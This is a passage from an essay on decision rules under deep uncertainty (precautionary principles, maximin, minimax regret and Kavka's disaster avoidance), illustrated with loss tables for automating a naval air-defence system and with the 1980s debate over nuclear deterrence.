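|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Limited automation | 1 | 40 | 60 | 6,000 |
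| Full automation | 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Human approval and full automation now have the same worst loss, so they tie under maximin. Comparing their next-worst losses, 100 and 2,000, would break the tie in favour of human approval. That would be an odd reason to prefer human approval, because the 2,000 is the defender's loss under full automation in an overwhelming attack, and the defender would lose 10,000 in the same attack under human approval.

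Gardiner's principle no longer applies, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. The ban applies too widely. Human approval and full automation could each plausibly lead to a catastrophe, so the ban would require the defender to give up both.

For the options in the table, the ban permits limited automation if catastrophe begins at 7,000 units, but if it begins at 5,000, the ban rules out every option and the principle gives no answer. In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson complains that writers on precaution rarely define "catastrophic" and asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

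Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they prohibit every option. Every action carries some risk, and so does doing nothing, so a rule that prohibits whatever might cause harm also prohibits the precautions it was supposed to recommend. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time. Someone thinking about Flight 655 will see human approval as the cautious choice, while someone thinking about the Stark will see automation that way.

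### Replies to the charge of paralysis

Defenders of precaution have attacked different premises of Sunstein's argument. The economist Alan Randall denies that every risk triggers the principle, since most formulations mention only serious or irreversible harm. His objection excludes trivial risks, but it doesn't exclude either catastrophe in the four-state table, because both are serious.

A related reply is to ignore dangers below some threshold of plausibility. This would help if only one of the catastrophes were far-fetched. But as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution also crosses the threshold. If the threshold is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and the malfunction and the overwhelming attack are each at 1 in 1,000, the defender still has to rule out both human approval and full automation.

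The threshold is also hard to set. Carter and Peterson ask whether it should fall as the possible damage gets worse. With a fixed threshold, the principle gives catastrophes no special treatment, but if the threshold falls, someone must decide how bad the damage is, and people with different interests will disagree. For example, a ship's crew and the passengers on nearby airliners would probably rank the two catastrophes differently.

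Carter and Peterson also distinguish the probability of harm from the quality of the evidence for it. A person may know for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species, and have only a weak reason to think that another has an 80% chance. It isn't obvious which deserves the stricter rule. A defender faces the same problem when engineers have tested a system thoroughly but intelligence officers are guessing about the enemy. A single probability threshold can't account for how strong the evidence is on each side.

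Randall also denies that the risks of acting and not acting usually balance. Steel supports this with many historical cases in which regulators waited too long and people suffered serious harm, while the supposed examples of excessive caution were often mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence about chemicals, where the firms that profit from delay have more influence than the people it harms, but much weaker evidence about defence. The Stark's crew waited too long and the Vincennes's crew acted too soon, and neither mistake was mild or reversible.

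Others suggest considering only the danger that a precaution is meant to prevent. Under this rule, a surgeon prescribing antibiotics to stop an infection would consider the infection but not the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. A commander who chose full automation to stop attacks and treated the risk of a malfunction as a separate matter would make the mistake Sunstein describes.

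Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) offers a narrower principle instead, based on three ideas: people sometimes underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that are expensive now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and some dangers have no known probability. For dangers of the last kind, his *Laws of Fear* (2005) recommends maximin, especially when the outcome would be extremely bad.

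In the four-state table, this leads to limited automation, because its worst loss is 6,000 rather than 10,000. The defender avoids paralysis by comparing the catastrophes instead of prohibiting every option that could lead to one. But if the only options are human approval and full automation, maximin still gives a tie, and the defender may then need at least a rough probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) notes that analysts can sometimes put the risk of a catastrophe between 1% and 10%, but at other times they may be unable to assign any probability.

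### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel's own answer is to adjust the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to fit one another, subject to two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least expensive precaution that passes this test. Steel's one military example is pre-emptive war. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a war such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, then precaution cannot justify it.

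To find a suitable version of the precautionary principle, the decision-maker sets a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as harm, and looks for the lowest standard of evidence that gives a consistent recommendation. Suppose the defender's target is to keep every loss below 5,000. The yearly probability is 0.001 for the malfunction condition and 0.0005 for an overwhelming attack.

1. If a bare possibility is enough evidence, the defender must reject all three options. No precaution passes the consistency test.
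2. The defender raises the standard until it is just above 0.0005. The overwhelming attack no longer counts, but the malfunction does. Only full automation is out.
3. Efficiency decides between the other two options. Leaving overwhelming attacks aside, limited automation loses about 9 units in an average year and human approval loses 20, so the defender picks limited automation.

If the two probabilities are swapped, the malfunction is the first scenario to be ruled out. Human approval and limited automation both exceed the loss target in an overwhelming attack, but full automation loses only 2,000 and meets it. The precautionary choice is then the system with no restrictions, which is reasonable if the enemy is the more likely source of catastrophe.

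Steel's method escapes paralysis only by treating the less likely catastrophe as if it could not happen. The choice can therefore depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, even when the difference is too small to measure. If they are equal, no standard of evidence separates them, and the defender must either reject every option or ignore both dangers.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

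In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary principles have a deeper problem. He looked for a claim so weak that every supporter of precaution should accept it. His claim was roughly that if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should choose the other, unless the risk is negligible. An outcome counts as "fatal" if it is worse than some limit.

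Peterson proved that even this claim contradicts three other conditions taken together. The first is dominance. The second is that a person can rank the options and that the rankings are never circular. The third, which Peterson called Archimedes, is that if a change makes a worse ordinary outcome more likely and a better one less likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

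The break-even failure probability is such a trade-off. At that probability in the original three-state table, a defender who minimises expected loss is indifferent between human approval and full automation. Peterson's minimal version of precaution still requires human approval, because only full automation can cause a disaster. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, also traces the conflict to the idea that people can trade the probability of an outcome against how good or bad it is.

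Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof as valid but rejects its premises. Peterson assumes that the decision-maker can list all the possible outcomes, yet precaution matters most when nobody can. Few people foresaw, for example, that the gases in refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also argues that anyone who believes in precaution has already rejected the Archimedes premise, because precaution means that ordinary benefits can't compensate for some outcomes. The proof then shows only that precaution conflicts with a view of trade-offs that its supporters already reject. This seems right, but it obliges them to say openly that no amount of everyday protection can justify a non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe.

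Boyer-Kassem's other objection is that Peterson's version compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose an overwhelming attack has a yearly probability of 0.001, and that under full automation four separate faults, each with a probability of 0.0005, could trigger the same loss of 10,000. The total risk from the faults is 0.002, twice the risk from the attack, but Peterson's version compares 0.001 with 0.0005 and favours full automation. A vendor could therefore make a system look safer by listing one fault as several less likely ones.

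Peterson defended the original claim in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem stood by the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stefánsson then gave new proofs in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) that need weaker assumptions and avoid some of the criticisms. The proofs concern people who accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, as most supporters of precaution do. A precautionary rule can allow such trade-offs by ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk, or by ignoring any catastrophic risk below a certain level, but Stefánsson shows that each approach has its own drawback.

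A defender who ignores small differences in probability can end up with circular preferences. Suppose each of twenty software upgrades improves protection against attacks but adds 0.0001 to the yearly probability of a malfunction. The defender considers each increase too small to matter and accepts every upgrade. Together, the twenty upgrades raise the probability by 0.002, which the defender does consider large enough to matter, and so the defender prefers the original system to the final one.

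A defender who ignores risks below a certain probability avoids the circle but can't judge systems one at a time. If the threshold is 0.001, ten systems that each have a 0.0005 probability of malfunctioning will all pass, although their combined risk is about 0.005. To prevent this, the defender would have to assess every system that the armed forces might ever use in a single decision, which Stefánsson calls obviously not feasible. Steel accepts the proofs but takes them to show which parts of standard decision theory a supporter of precaution must give up. The proofs don't apply to people who cannot say which of two outcomes is more likely.

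### Comparing the two catastrophes

Precaution can settle part of the choice even when both the attack and the defence could be catastrophic. Limited automation loses 4,000 less than human approval in an overwhelming attack, and only 60 more when the malfunction condition occurs. Counting just these two states, human approval has the lower expected loss only if the malfunction condition is more than about 67 times as likely as the attack. Ordinary fast attacks strengthen the case for limited automation. A defender can therefore favour limited automation without knowing either probability precisely, as long as the restrictions hold and the mild measures would help in an overwhelming attack.

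Choosing between limited and full automation is much harder. Full automation saves another 4,000 in an overwhelming attack but loses 9,940 more in a malfunction. The next table gives the expected losses when the yearly probability is 0.001 for the malfunction condition and 0.2 for the fast attack.

| Yearly probability of an overwhelming attack | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
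|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 | 30.0 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.002 | 40.0 | 20.9 | 17.6 |

Full automation becomes the best option once the annual probability of an overwhelming attack passes about 0.0012, or once in 840 years. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a rare event precisely enough to know whether it is above that threshold.

Cautious estimates can also change which option comes out ahead without anyone noticing. Manson worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists pass their figures to regulators who then apply a cautious rule. Suppose the best estimate of the probability of an overwhelming attack is 0.002, so that full automation comes out ahead. If the engineers double their malfunction estimate to be safe, full automation's expected loss rises to 27.6, and limited automation is better at 20.9.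 If the intelligence officers then double their attack estimate for the same reason, full automation is better again, with an expected loss of 31.6 against 32.9.

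## Minimax regret: limiting the largest mistake in hindsight

A defender who cannot estimate how likely each catastrophe is can still work out how much worse each option might turn out than the best one available. Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which uses this comparison, in 1951. An option's regret in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss any available option has in that state. The defender finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

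Regret here means the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the option that would have turned out best. If an attack kills many people under every option, a defender who chose the least bad one has a regret of zero, even if they grieve.

### Regrets in the loss table

The next table gives the regrets for the original three states and for a fourth, the overwhelming attack. The smallest losses in the four states are 0, 10, 0 and 2,000.

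| Option | Calm | Fast attack | Malfunction condition | Overwhelming attack | Largest in first three states | Largest in all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 90 | 0 | 8,000 | 90 | 8,000 |
| Limited automation | 1 | 30 | 60 | 4,000 | 60 | 4,000 |
| Full automation | 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Limited automation ranks first under minimax regret with or without the fourth state. The rule also ranks human approval above full automation, although the two tie under maximin with worst-case losses of 10,000. Human approval has a regret of 8,000 in an overwhelming attack, because even full automation would lose 2,000. Full automation has a regret of 10,000 in a malfunction, because another choice would have avoided the entire loss.

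Minimax regret gives little weight to disasters that the defender's choice barely affects. Suppose the three-state table also included a total war, with a loss of 50,000 under human approval or limited automation and 49,990 under full automation. Maximin would then favour full automation, because its worst loss is 10 units smaller. The regrets in the new state are 10, 10 and 0, so minimax regret would still favour limited automation.

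*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as one reason planners like the rule. The paper also tests the rule on made-up problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Picking the option with the lowest worst-case cost led to an average cost of 0.343, minimax regret led to 0.329, and minimising expected cost led to 0.325, the lowest possible average. Minimax regret did well, but equally likely scenarios suit a rule that ignores probabilities.

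### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. The following example uses new figures and only two states.

| Option | Loss in an attack | Loss in a malfunction | Largest regret without the counterstrike | Largest regret with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
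| Full automation | 10 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Automatic counterstrike | 0 | 200 | – | 200 |

With two options, the rule favours human approval, whose largest regret is 90, compared with 95 for full automation. Then someone proposes an automatic counterstrike, which stops an attack completely but does 200 units of damage after a false alarm. Nobody who follows the rule would choose it, but it lowers the smallest possible loss in an attack from 10 to 0, which raises the largest regret of human approval to 100. The largest regret of full automation comes from a malfunction and stays at 95, so the rule now favours full automation.

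The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest, a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies this principle because the defender scores each option on its own losses. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for ranges of probability.

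This matters when someone with an interest in the result controls the list of options. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit it. A contractor who wants to sell full automation could also offer a more aggressive system that nobody is expected to buy. If the defender believes that system would stop attacks completely, human approval looks worse by comparison.

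Adding an option can change the choice under minimax regret only if the new option is better than all the others in at least one state. This is one of the conditions that the economist Jörg Stoye uses to characterise minimax regret, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Sellers sometimes add an inferior version of a product to make the original look more attractive, which psychologists call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that this cannot work on someone who follows minimax regret.

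In the original loss table, the defender would still choose limited automation if someone added an option that the defender then rejected. The smallest losses in a calm year and in a malfunction are already 0. The smallest loss in an attack can fall only from 10 to 0, which would leave the largest regret of limited automation at 60.

Removing an option, however, can change the ranking. Suppose the defender first bans full automation as too dangerous and then applies minimax regret to the other two options. The smallest loss in an attack is now 40, so the regret of human approval falls from 90 to 60 and it ties with limited automation. Limited automation had led human approval only because the comparison included full automation, which came last by a factor of more than a hundred.

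Comparing the options two at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first of three systems loses 0, 50 and 100 in three states, the second loses 100, 0 and 50, and the third loses 50, 100 and 0. The first beats the second because its largest regret is 50, while the second's is 100. By the same margin, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons can decide the winner.

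A better remedy is to measure every option against the best result anyone could achieve in each state, even if no listed option achieves it. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, do this by calculating the best possible policy for every state they consider. Adding or removing options then doesn't change the regrets of the others. But a defender would need to agree with others on what is achievable. If they agree that zero loss is achievable in every state, regret equals loss and the rule becomes the same as maximin.

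In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), the economist Charles Manski argues that Chernoff's objection is weaker than it looks, because Chernoff relied on intuition and never argued that people who minimise regret end up worse off. Someone making a decision wants a good result from the options they have, and Manski sees no reason why they should care whether they would have chosen consistently from a different list. He thinks the only rule everyone must accept when probabilities are unknown is to avoid dominated options. Minimax regret is one of several reasonable ways to choose among the others.

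This answer works well when nobody has tampered with the list of options, as with the known treatments for a disease. It works less well for weapons procurement, where the contractor who adds the extra option is part of the problem the defender faces.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats dependence on the list of options as a sign that the decision-maker lacks definite probabilities. When each state has a single probability, an option's expected regret is its expected loss minus an amount that is the same for every option. At the baseline probabilities this amount is 2, so the expected regrets are 18 for human approval, 6.9 for limited automation and 11.6 for full automation. Adding an option may change the amount subtracted, but the change is equal for all three, so their order stays the same. A new option can reorder the existing ones only when the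 defender has no such probabilities and compares the largest regrets instead.

### Automating a small share

So far the defender has chosen one option for everything, but a navy could automate some of its ships and leave the rest under human approval. Minimax regret often favours such a split. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works. Nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either the whole population survives or nobody does. If half get each, exactly half survive, and the largest regret falls from the whole population to half of it. Manski thinks a health agency could reasonably choose either policy.

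When the choice is between a familiar option and a new one, Manski derives a formula for the share that should get the new one:

Share = largest possible gain from the new option / (largest possible gain + largest possible extra loss)

Full automation can save 90 units in an attack and lose 10,000 in a malfunction, so the share of ships to automate under minimax regret is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%. At that share, the regret is about 89 in either state. A defender who minimises expected loss never gains by automating only some of the ships, because expected loss changes linearly with the share. At the baseline probabilities, and with no limited automation available, that defender would automate every ship.

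Automating 0.9% of the fleet reduces the largest regret by less than 1 unit. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for cases with large fixed costs. Developing an automated system for one ship in a hundred is probably such a case.

Splitting helps more if limited automation is available. With three-quarters of the ships under limited automation and a quarter under human approval, the largest regret is 45, compared with 60 if every ship has limited automation. But the expected annual loss rises from 8.9 to 11.6.

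All these figures assume that losses scale with the share of ships automated. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note that most work on the subject makes this assumption, which requires that what happens to one unit doesn't affect the others. It fails if a single automated ship can start a war. A malfunction then causes a loss of 10,000 whether the navy automates one ship or all of them. The largest regret is therefore 10,000 for any amount of automation, and a defender following the rule would automate nothing. Manski recognises a similar limit in climate policy. A government can tax some polluters and not others, but it can't confine the warming to the people who cause it, since "we inhabit one Earth".

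The defender could still automate 0.9% of ships on average by drawing lots, with a 0.9% chance of automating every ship, and the average regrets would be the same as before. After the draw, however, the navy has either no automation or the full risk of a 10,000-unit loss, and few governments would want to explain choosing between them by lottery. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the evidence leaves enough doubt about which policy is better, every minimax-regret rule in the problems they studied sometimes calls for randomising. Because randomising may be difficult in practice, they worked out which rule requires it least often.

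Another argument for splitting is that the defender learns from the automated share. In Manski's example, a school district tries out a preparatory programme for high school. Under the rule, the district first puts 32.5% of pupils in the programme, then raises the share to 100% over four years as good results come in. But from a small trial the defender would learn a good deal about the benefits of automation, though very little about its main danger. If it had a thousand bases and automated nine of them, it would see about two attacks a year on those nine and soon learn how well the system handled them, but it would wait about 110 years for the first malfunction.

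### Comparisons with maximin and expected loss

Savage's main argument for minimax regret was that the alternative, maximin, was "ultra-pessimistic". In a passage Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage complained that maximin can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

Suppose doctors know how well an old drug works and can run a trial of a new one. In the worst case, the new drug is inferior, and any plan that might lead them to adopt it does worse than never adopting it. Under maximin, they therefore keep the old drug whatever the trial shows. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for a large class of policy decisions. Under minimax regret, never adopting the new drug can also be a mistake, because it might be much better. The best plan is then close to the common-sense one of using whichever drug has the higher success rate. Heal and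 Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, likewise consider minimax regret less conservative than maximin because it accounts for missed opportunities.

*Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (Clarke, 2015) compares the rules using an example in which cutting emissions costs C and climate change could do damage L. The cuts might prevent the damage, they might prove unnecessary, or the damage might happen anyway.

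- **Expected cost.** Cut emissions if C is less than L multiplied by the probability that the cuts prevent the damage.
- **Maximin.** Never cut emissions if there is any chance that the cuts will fail, because the worst outcome is then C + L instead of L.
- **Minimax regret.** Cut emissions if L is more than twice C. The regret from wasted cuts is C, and the regret from failing to make cuts that would have worked is L − C.

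Maximin leads to inaction here, although people often think of it as the cautious rule. The minimax-regret condition is much more sensible, and Clarke thinks it could justify the common view that governments should act when the threatened damage is large compared with the cost. But someone minimising expected cost would use the same condition if they thought the cuts had exactly a 50% chance of preventing the damage. Clarke also accepts that an analyst must decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, so the method still depends partly on probabilities.

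DeCanio and colleagues applied minimax regret to a larger problem. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, giving 42 possible states. The discount rate sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. They found the best path for cutting emissions in each state, then looked for the path whose largest regret across all 42 was as small as possible.

They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damage. The rule always selected a path designed for a discount rate of 2%, near the bottom of the range, probably because doing nothing is so expensive at low discount rates. In one example, climate change with no emissions cuts costs 0.79% of the value of future world output at a rate of 5%, and 42% at a rate of 1%. The selected path kept peak warming below 2°C in seven of the nine cases. They argue that people who disagree about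 the discount rate might all accept this path, since it limits how wrong the policy can be from anyone's point of view. They did not run maximin or expected utility on the same model, so the study doesn't show how much difference the choice of rule makes.

*The Min-max Regret and the Max Expected Utility Strategies* (Mori, 2012) compares regret with expected utility. Mori used 12 scenarios for the damage from 3°C of warming, from less than 1% to 27% of world output. Under ordinary minimax regret, only the mildest and most severe scenarios would have mattered, however implausible they were. Mori therefore weighted the regrets by probability and gave extra weight to large ones. This version led to lower emissions than maximising expected utility.

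*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) shows that in a broad class of planning problems, too, the result essentially depends on two extreme scenarios. A climate planner who minimises regret tends to do more to prevent harm because the largest regrets come from doing too little. In the loss table the largest regret comes from automating, so the same rule leads the defender towards restraint.

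### A regret of 90 against a regret of 10,000

If limited automation is unavailable, the largest regret is 90 for human approval and 10,000 for full automation, so minimax regret favours human approval by a wide margin. But as in Clarke's example, comparing the two regrets directly amounts to treating the two states as equally likely. At the baseline, a fast attack is 200 times as likely as the malfunction condition, and full automation has the lower expected loss.

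The argument for using the rule anyway is that the probability of a malfunction may be unknowable. The result also holds despite large errors in the estimated losses. Someone who overestimated the damage from a malfunction a hundredfold would still be right to choose human approval under this rule, because 100 is more than 90. Fat tails are as much a problem here as for expected loss, though. Both regrets are infinite unless losses are capped, and then the answer depends on where the cap is.

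More seriously, the rule gives a defender no reason to make malfunctions rarer. A system that fails once in ten years has the same largest regret as one that fails once in a million years. Engineers can improve a system's ranking only by reducing the damage a failure does. Encouraging that is useful, but it is hard to defend a rule that ignores a 100,000-fold improvement in reliability.

A defender with a range of probabilities can instead compare the largest expected regret of each option. With the ranges used earlier (0.05 to 0.4 for an attack and 0.0001 to 0.01 for a malfunction), the largest expected regret is 13.2 for limited automation, 36 for human approval and 101.9 for full automation. If the top of the malfunction range is lowered to 0.001, full automation does slightly better than limited automation, with a largest expected regret of 11.9 compared with 12.7.

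*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) offers a way to avoid such a sharp cutoff. The defender gives each set of probabilities a weight and multiplies its expected regret by that weight. Suppose malfunction probabilities up to 0.001 get a weight of 1 and higher ones, up to 0.01, get a smaller weight. The rule then selects full automation if the smaller weight is below about 0.12 and limited automation if it is above. The defender can take likelihood into account this way, but has to justify the weight.

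The rule can also mislead when the regrets are similar. If full automation is excluded, human approval and limited automation both have a maximum regret of 60, even though limited automation has the lower expected loss throughout the ranges used earlier.

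## Disaster avoidance and the dispute over nuclear deterrence

Minimax regret ignores likelihood even when the defender knows a little about it. A commander may not know how often an automated system will malfunction but still be sure that the enemy will attack more often. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for people in roughly this position.

In a 1980 paper on nuclear weapons, Kavka described each superpower's decision as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a greater risk of a lesser one. Keeping its weapons to deter its rival might lead to nuclear war, while giving them up might lead to domination by the rival, which Kavka considered less terrible but more likely. The choice between full automation and human approval has the same structure, with a malfunction as the graver disaster and a fast attack as the lesser one.

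### Kavka's principle

Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin suits a choice like this. To maximise expected utility, a government needs to know how probable nuclear war is under each policy. According to Seager's *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (1984), Kavka thought people had some intuitive idea of how these risks compared, but did not reliably know the probabilities.

Maximin needs no probabilities, but a government that uses it ignores what it can judge about which disaster is more likely. If disarmament removed the danger of nuclear war, maximin would favour disarming even when deterrence carried a one-in-a-billion chance of war and disarmament made domination certain. The choice would also fail Rawls's condition that the guaranteed minimum be acceptable, since life under a hostile superpower is hardly acceptable.

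Kavka's alternative, the disaster avoidance principle, applies under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty, where the person choosing has no reliable figures for how likely or how bad the outcomes are but can confidently rank them on both scales. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, quotes Kavka as saying that in a choice between potential disasters of this kind, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence".

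The argument for deterrence then runs as follows.

1. Nuclear war and domination are both disasters, and leaders can rank their probabilities but not measure them.
2. War is less likely if a country keeps its weapons than domination is if the country gives them up.
3. Keeping the weapons therefore offers the better chance of avoiding both disasters. It is the rational choice even though it makes the worse disaster more likely.

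Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence is permissible from a utilitarian point of view. It could still be wrong for other reasons, because a country that practises it threatens to kill millions of innocent people. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka argues that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate, even if carrying it out would be wrong, because the intention may prevent the attack.

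McMahan found a gap between steps 2 and 3. Either policy can lead to either disaster, so the comparison should use each policy's total risk of disaster. Suppose that deterrence carries a 3% chance of war and a 2% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 0.1% chance of war and a 4% chance of domination. Step 2 is true, because the 3% chance of war under deterrence is lower than the 4% chance of domination under disarmament. But disarmament is safer overall, with a total risk of 4.1% against 5% for deterrence.

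For his argument to work, Kavka has to assume that war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this because a country without nuclear weapons is a poor target for a pre-emptive strike, and because supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that small weaknesses in American forces might let the Soviet Union coerce a surrender.

The loss table avoids this problem only because it is simple. On a real ship, either the crew or an automated system may miss an attack or shoot down an airliner. A commander applying Kavka's principle would have to add up both risks under each option before ranking the options.

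### Lackey's four rules

The philosopher Douglas Lackey reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka's in "Missiles and Morals" (1982). He applied minimax, dominance, disaster avoidance and expected value to the choice between deterrence and disarmament, and found that all four favoured disarmament, according to Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*.

Minimax (maximin applied to losses) favours disarmament because a war between two nuclear powers would kill more people than an attack on a country that could not retaliate. The dominance argument, probably the weakest of the four, is that disarmament does better whatever the rival does. But a policy can do better in every state and still be the worse choice if it makes the bad states more likely, and a rival may well be more willing to attack a country without nuclear weapons. Seager considers the probability of each outcome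 under each policy crucial, and thinks a dominance argument would gain some force only if nobody had any information about those probabilities.

Kavka and Lackey applied disaster avoidance to the same policies and got opposite answers, apparently because they counted different things as disasters. Kavka counted domination as a disaster. Lackey treated deaths as the main effect to consider, though he also discussed nuclear blackmail. Disarmament may well offer the lower chance of disaster if only nuclear war counts, but deterrence may if domination counts too.

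The expected-value argument is the easiest to check, because Lackey put a number on it. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, explains that he compared the likeliest kind of war under deterrence, with both sides firing, with the likeliest kind after American disarmament, with only one side firing. He estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If lives are what matter, deterrence is the better policy only if

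P(two-sided war under deterrence) < P(one-sided attack after disarmament) / 15.

If a disarmed United States faced a 1% chance of nuclear attack each year, deterrence would have to keep the annual chance of a two-sided war below about 0.067%, or once in 1,500 years. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that much safer.

This is a break-even calculation like the one for full automation, but the loss table has a stricter requirement because the gap between its disasters is wider. With attacks once in five years, full automation has a lower expected loss than human approval only if an attack is at least about 120 times as likely as a malfunction. At the baseline probabilities, an attack is 200 times as likely.

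Lackey's figure of fifteen is a minimum. By 1985 scientists were warning that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, which would raise the figure. But it also leaves out the possibility of domination without an attack, and counting that loss favours deterrence. Suppose domination is half as bad as a one-sided attack, and disarmament brings a 10% chance of domination as well as a 1% chance of attack. The expected loss from disarmament is six times the loss from attack alone, and deterrence has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of a two-sided war is below 0.4%. The critical ratio falls from fifteen to two and a half, so Lackey's number depends on the decision to count only lives.

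### What Hardin and Kavka answered

Kavka and the political philosopher Russell Hardin published replies in 1983, and Lackey answered them in the same journal with *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Hardin contrasted unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament. If both sides can disarm together, a country does not have to choose between keeping its arsenal and giving it up alone.

Hardin also gave McMahan two reasons to doubt that American disarmament would make nuclear war less likely. The Soviet Union might attack to stop the United States from rearming, or, with the American arsenal gone, it might attack China. McMahan answered that to prevent rearmament the Soviets would have to destroy every nuclear reactor in the United States, and that the worldwide fallout would deter them. As for China, he thought the Soviets feared damage to their reputation more than an American response.

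The reply about rearmament is not very convincing. McMahan relies elsewhere on the possibility of American rearmament to discourage the Soviets from blackmail and conventional war. If that possibility is real enough to deter them, it also gives them a reason to strike early, and they might try to do so without hitting every reactor.

In the later version of his argument, Kavka asked only whether minimum deterrence was better than unilateral disarmament. He dropped the superpowers' existing policy from the comparison because he had come to think that minimum deterrence was far better on utilitarian grounds. McMahan uses a similar term, minimal deterrence, for keeping the smallest arsenal that can reliably deter a nuclear attack and using it only for that purpose.

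This concedes much to critics like Lackey, because it removes the arsenals that would do the most damage. It also weakens the fifteen-to-one argument. If a war between two small arsenals caused only five times the deaths of a one-sided attack, deterrence would have to make war only five times less likely, instead of fifteen times.

### McMahan's rule

McMahan argued that the United States would do better to disarm and strengthen its conventional defences than to continue with deterrence as it stood. He also thought that minimal deterrence had much to recommend it, and did not claim that disarmament was the best policy.

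The argument depends on a rule for comparing two policies. A policy is better if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one. The rule applies only if the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction, and if the increase and the policy's other bad effects do not together outweigh the benefit.

McMahan's principle can give a different answer from Kavka's. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 1% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 2% chance of war and a 10% chance of domination. The total chance of disaster is 11% under deterrence and 12% under disarmament, so Kavka would keep the weapons. McMahan would disarm, because the chance of war, the worse disaster, falls by 8 percentage points while the chance of domination rises by only 9.

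McMahan acknowledges that his rule works only when the worse disaster is fairly likely to begin with. If the chance of war under deterrence were very low, disarmament could hardly reduce it, while the chance of domination, also low under deterrence, could rise much more. He therefore argued that deterrence had a significant chance of leading to war, perhaps within 30 years. Each side was building weapons that could destroy the other's missiles, which gave both a reason to strike first. Deterrence also encouraged other countries to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the superpowers hostile to each other. Finally, either side might launch in the mistaken belief that it was under attack, since false alarms were "disturbingly frequent".

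Some of the argument depends on how McMahan distinguishes domination from nuclear war. If the Soviets dropped one or two bombs to force a surrender, he would count the damage as part of the harm of domination rather than as a nuclear war. This makes it easier to argue that disarmament reduces the chance of nuclear war. It also makes domination worse, though he thinks it would still be much less bad than a full-scale war.

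### Future generations

How much extra risk of domination a country should accept depends on how much worse war would be, so McMahan spends most of the essay on that comparison. He thinks most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living, and that any government formed after a nuclear war would be authoritarian anyway. But his main concern is for people not yet born, because a nuclear war might prevent them from ever existing.

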